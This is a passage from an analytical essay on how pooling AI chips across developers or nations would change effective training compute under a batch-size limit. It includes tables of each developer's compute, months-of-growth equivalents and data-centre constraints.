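All these figures assume a three-month deadline, and extending it helps a great deal. With ten times the chips and six months, the reference run could take twice as many steps. Even if its batch stayed at 63 million tokens, it could train a 33-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens, for about 16 times the original effective compute.

If the batch size grew with the number of tokens under the D^0.47 law, the run could process 3.7 times the original tokens and train a model 5.4 times the original size. Its effective compute would be almost 20 times the original, nearly matching the 20-fold increase in raw compute from using ten times the chips for twice as long. A three-month run that only added parameters would need a hundred times the chips to reach about the same effective compute.

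An actor with ten times the chips may therefore do better to wait another three months than to try to get ten times more. Waiting has a disadvantage, because at recent rates the compute used in frontier training runs grows by about half in three months. The comparison assumes that training steps take no longer as the model grows.

### How much compute there is to pool

Estimates of the world's AI compute usually count H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines the unit by comparing each chip's peak 8-bit performance with that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit doesn't account for network speed or for whether chips from different makers could work together in one run.

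By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if chips take one quarter to install after sale, or about 12 million if they take two. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continued, about 50 million would be in operation by the end of 2026.

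Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best estimates of how much compute each developer uses, as of December 2025. The table compares these estimates with the total if all five developers pooled their chips, and with the total if one project had all 16 million chips then in operation.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | k if all five pool | k if the whole world pools |
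|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.1 | 13 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6.2 | 16 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10 | 26 |

Together the five used about 6.1 million chips, or 38 per cent of those in operation. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

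If each developer's largest run uses the same share of its chips before and after pooling, these values of k apply directly to that run. With tokens fixed, pooling all five developers' chips would then give about 3.1 times OpenAI's effective compute and 6.4 times SpaceXAI's. Pooling all the chips in the world would give only about 6.1 times OpenAI's.

Ownership is more concentrated than use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Pooling all five companies' chips would give only 2.8 times the compute Google already owned.

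Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. If those shares hold for the 16 million chips in operation, a US national project that gathered every chip in the country would have about 11.5 million, 6.6 times as many as OpenAI used. A Chinese project that did the same would have about 1.6 million, slightly fewer than OpenAI used.

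Based on these shares, an American national project would have roughly 7.2 times as much compute as a Chinese one. If the Chinese project could train a compute-optimal model that just reached the token limit, and the American project could use its extra compute only to add parameters, the batch size limit would reduce the American lead in effective compute to about 5.2 times.

#### The size of the largest run

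Developers use only a small part of their compute for any one training run, so they can enlarge their biggest run without using anyone else's chips. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known. Most developers no longer publish their training compute, and outside estimates can be rough. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute was known.

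At the recent growth rate of five times a year, the largest training run would have reached the reference run's 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025. The reference run needs about 160,000 H100s for three months, which is 9 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at that time. Using all its own compute, OpenAI could have done a run almost 11 times as large as the reference run. A run on every chip in the world would have been about 100 times as large as the reference run.

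| Chips used for the run | k | Effective compute with tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run | 1 | 1 |
| All of OpenAI's | 11 | 6.8 |
| All chips in operation worldwide | 100 | 19 |

If OpenAI had already put all its own chips into the run, pooling the world's compute would give it nine times as many chips but only 2.8 times as much effective compute. The first chips added to a run raise effective compute the most, and a large developer can supply these itself. A smaller developer has fewer chips of its own to redirect, so it has more to gain from pooling.

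This comparison probably understates the gain from pooling, because the best mix of parameters and batch size does much better than parameters alone when k is this large. It also assumes that developers would use their chips for nothing else for three months, which neither OpenAI nor a worldwide project would do.

### The gain in months of frontier growth

Another way to judge the payoff is by how long a developer would have to wait to reach the same effective compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. At that rate, an m-fold gain in effective compute is equivalent to ln(m)/ln(5) years of growth.

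| Compute (k) | Gain with tokens fixed | Gain with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 14 months | 17 months |
| 30 | 18 months | 25 months |
| 100 | 22 months | 34 months |
| Unlimited | 30 months | no ceiling |

An actor with ten times the compute loses about three months of its lead to the limit, and one with a hundred times the compute loses a year. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the growth rate is four to six times a year, so the 14 months could be anywhere from about 12 to 16.

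The conversion assumes that rivals can keep turning compute into capability at the full rate. If they run into the same batch size limit, their progress will slow because they too will have to add parameters on a fixed number of tokens. An actor that jumps ahead with ten times the compute then has a smaller capability advantage, but its lead is still the full 17 months because its rivals need that long to get ten times the chips themselves.

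In another respect, the table is too generous. Frontier models also improve through better algorithms, data and post-training. A model made only by pooling compute doesn't have the improvements that rivals will discover in the meantime, so rivals should catch up in overall capability sooner than the growth of compute alone suggests.

Growth in frontier training compute may also slow. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of the past two years, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025, so leading developers have been taking a growing share of the total. Epoch AI expects their growth to slow within a few years unless chip production speeds up sharply, because they will run out of compute to take over from other users. If frontier training compute then grew threefold a year, a 6.4-fold gain would equal about 20 months of growth instead of 14.

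By then, however, there would be less compute left to pool. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leading companies start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five, so adding everyone else's chips becomes less valuable.

| Share held by the two leaders | k from adding all other chips | Effective compute with tokens fixed |
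|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.2 |

The batch size limit matters least for small increases in compute. In the last row, it takes away almost none of the gain.

### What this means for consolidation

When a batch size limit binds, consolidating compute can still improve training because the extra chips can be used to train a larger model. If the only alternative to a compute-optimal run were to leave those chips idle, consolidation would not help training. With the option of a larger model, an actor that pools three to ten times its own compute keeps about 65 to 90 per cent of the gain it would have without a limit. At the scale of the reference run, faster steps might let it keep nearly all of that gain.

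The argument is stronger for very large pools. Going from ten to a hundred times the compute takes ten times as many chips but only triples effective compute, and this estimate is doubtful because the model becomes so undertrained. An actor planning to pool a hundred times the compute would need a larger batch or a longer run as well as a larger model.

Location may be a tighter limit than batch size. Chips brought under one owner stay in their existing buildings, and slow links between sites favour a smaller model. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about nine times what the reference run needs, so a run at that site alone could have about six times the effective compute. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

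An actor that wanted more of the pooled chips in one place would have to move them or build a new site, and gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. In that time, frontier training compute would grow 25-fold at the current rate, more than the roughly 19-fold gain from using a hundred times the compute with tokens fixed. Consolidation therefore brings gains soonest where one partner already has a very large site.

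Pooling compute would also make moving data between chips the main problem sooner. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected runs to reach the efficient limit of about 10^28 FLOP in three years and the absolute limit of about 10^31 FLOP in seven, assuming training compute grew 4.2-fold a year. An actor that pooled ten times the reference run's compute would reach the efficient limit immediately.

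Companies already pool compute on a smaller scale. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone adds about 25 per cent to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Even if all of that increase went into training a larger model on the same number of tokens, less than 1 per cent of the compute would be wasted.

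#### Rival uses for the chips

The gain from a larger model has to compete with other uses for the same chips:

- **Longer runs:** Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile run by weighing extra training time against the better hardware, algorithms and budgets that a later start would bring.
- **Reinforcement learning:** Surplus chips can generate and score more attempts in parallel.
- **Experiments:** Many small runs can go on side by side without sharing a batch, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final training runs.
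- **Deployment:** OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run models for its users.

The batch size limit largely doesn't affect experiments and deployment, so consolidating compute could be worthwhile even if it didn't improve the main training run. The owner of a pool of chips might use some of them to make the run three to ten times larger, where the returns are still good, and use the rest for research. Judging the pool's value by its largest possible training run would then understate what the owner gains.

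Before chips are pooled, their owners use them for research and to serve paying customers. Redirecting them to one enormous, undertrained model means giving up that work. The last chips added to a hundredfold pool are the hardest to justify, because they add little to the training run but still displace other work.

Published analyses of consolidation and AI takeoff do not appear to estimate the value of this option. In the closest work, on the limits of training, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph hold the number of tokens per parameter fixed, and Epoch AI's summary of their work sets undertraining aside as inefficient. Epoch AI's estimates of compute shares count each developer's chips but not how many of them a single run could use. Under a tight deadline, a forecast will overstate the gain from a large merger if it treats effective compute as proportional to pooled chips, and understate it if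 it caps the gain at the batch size limit.
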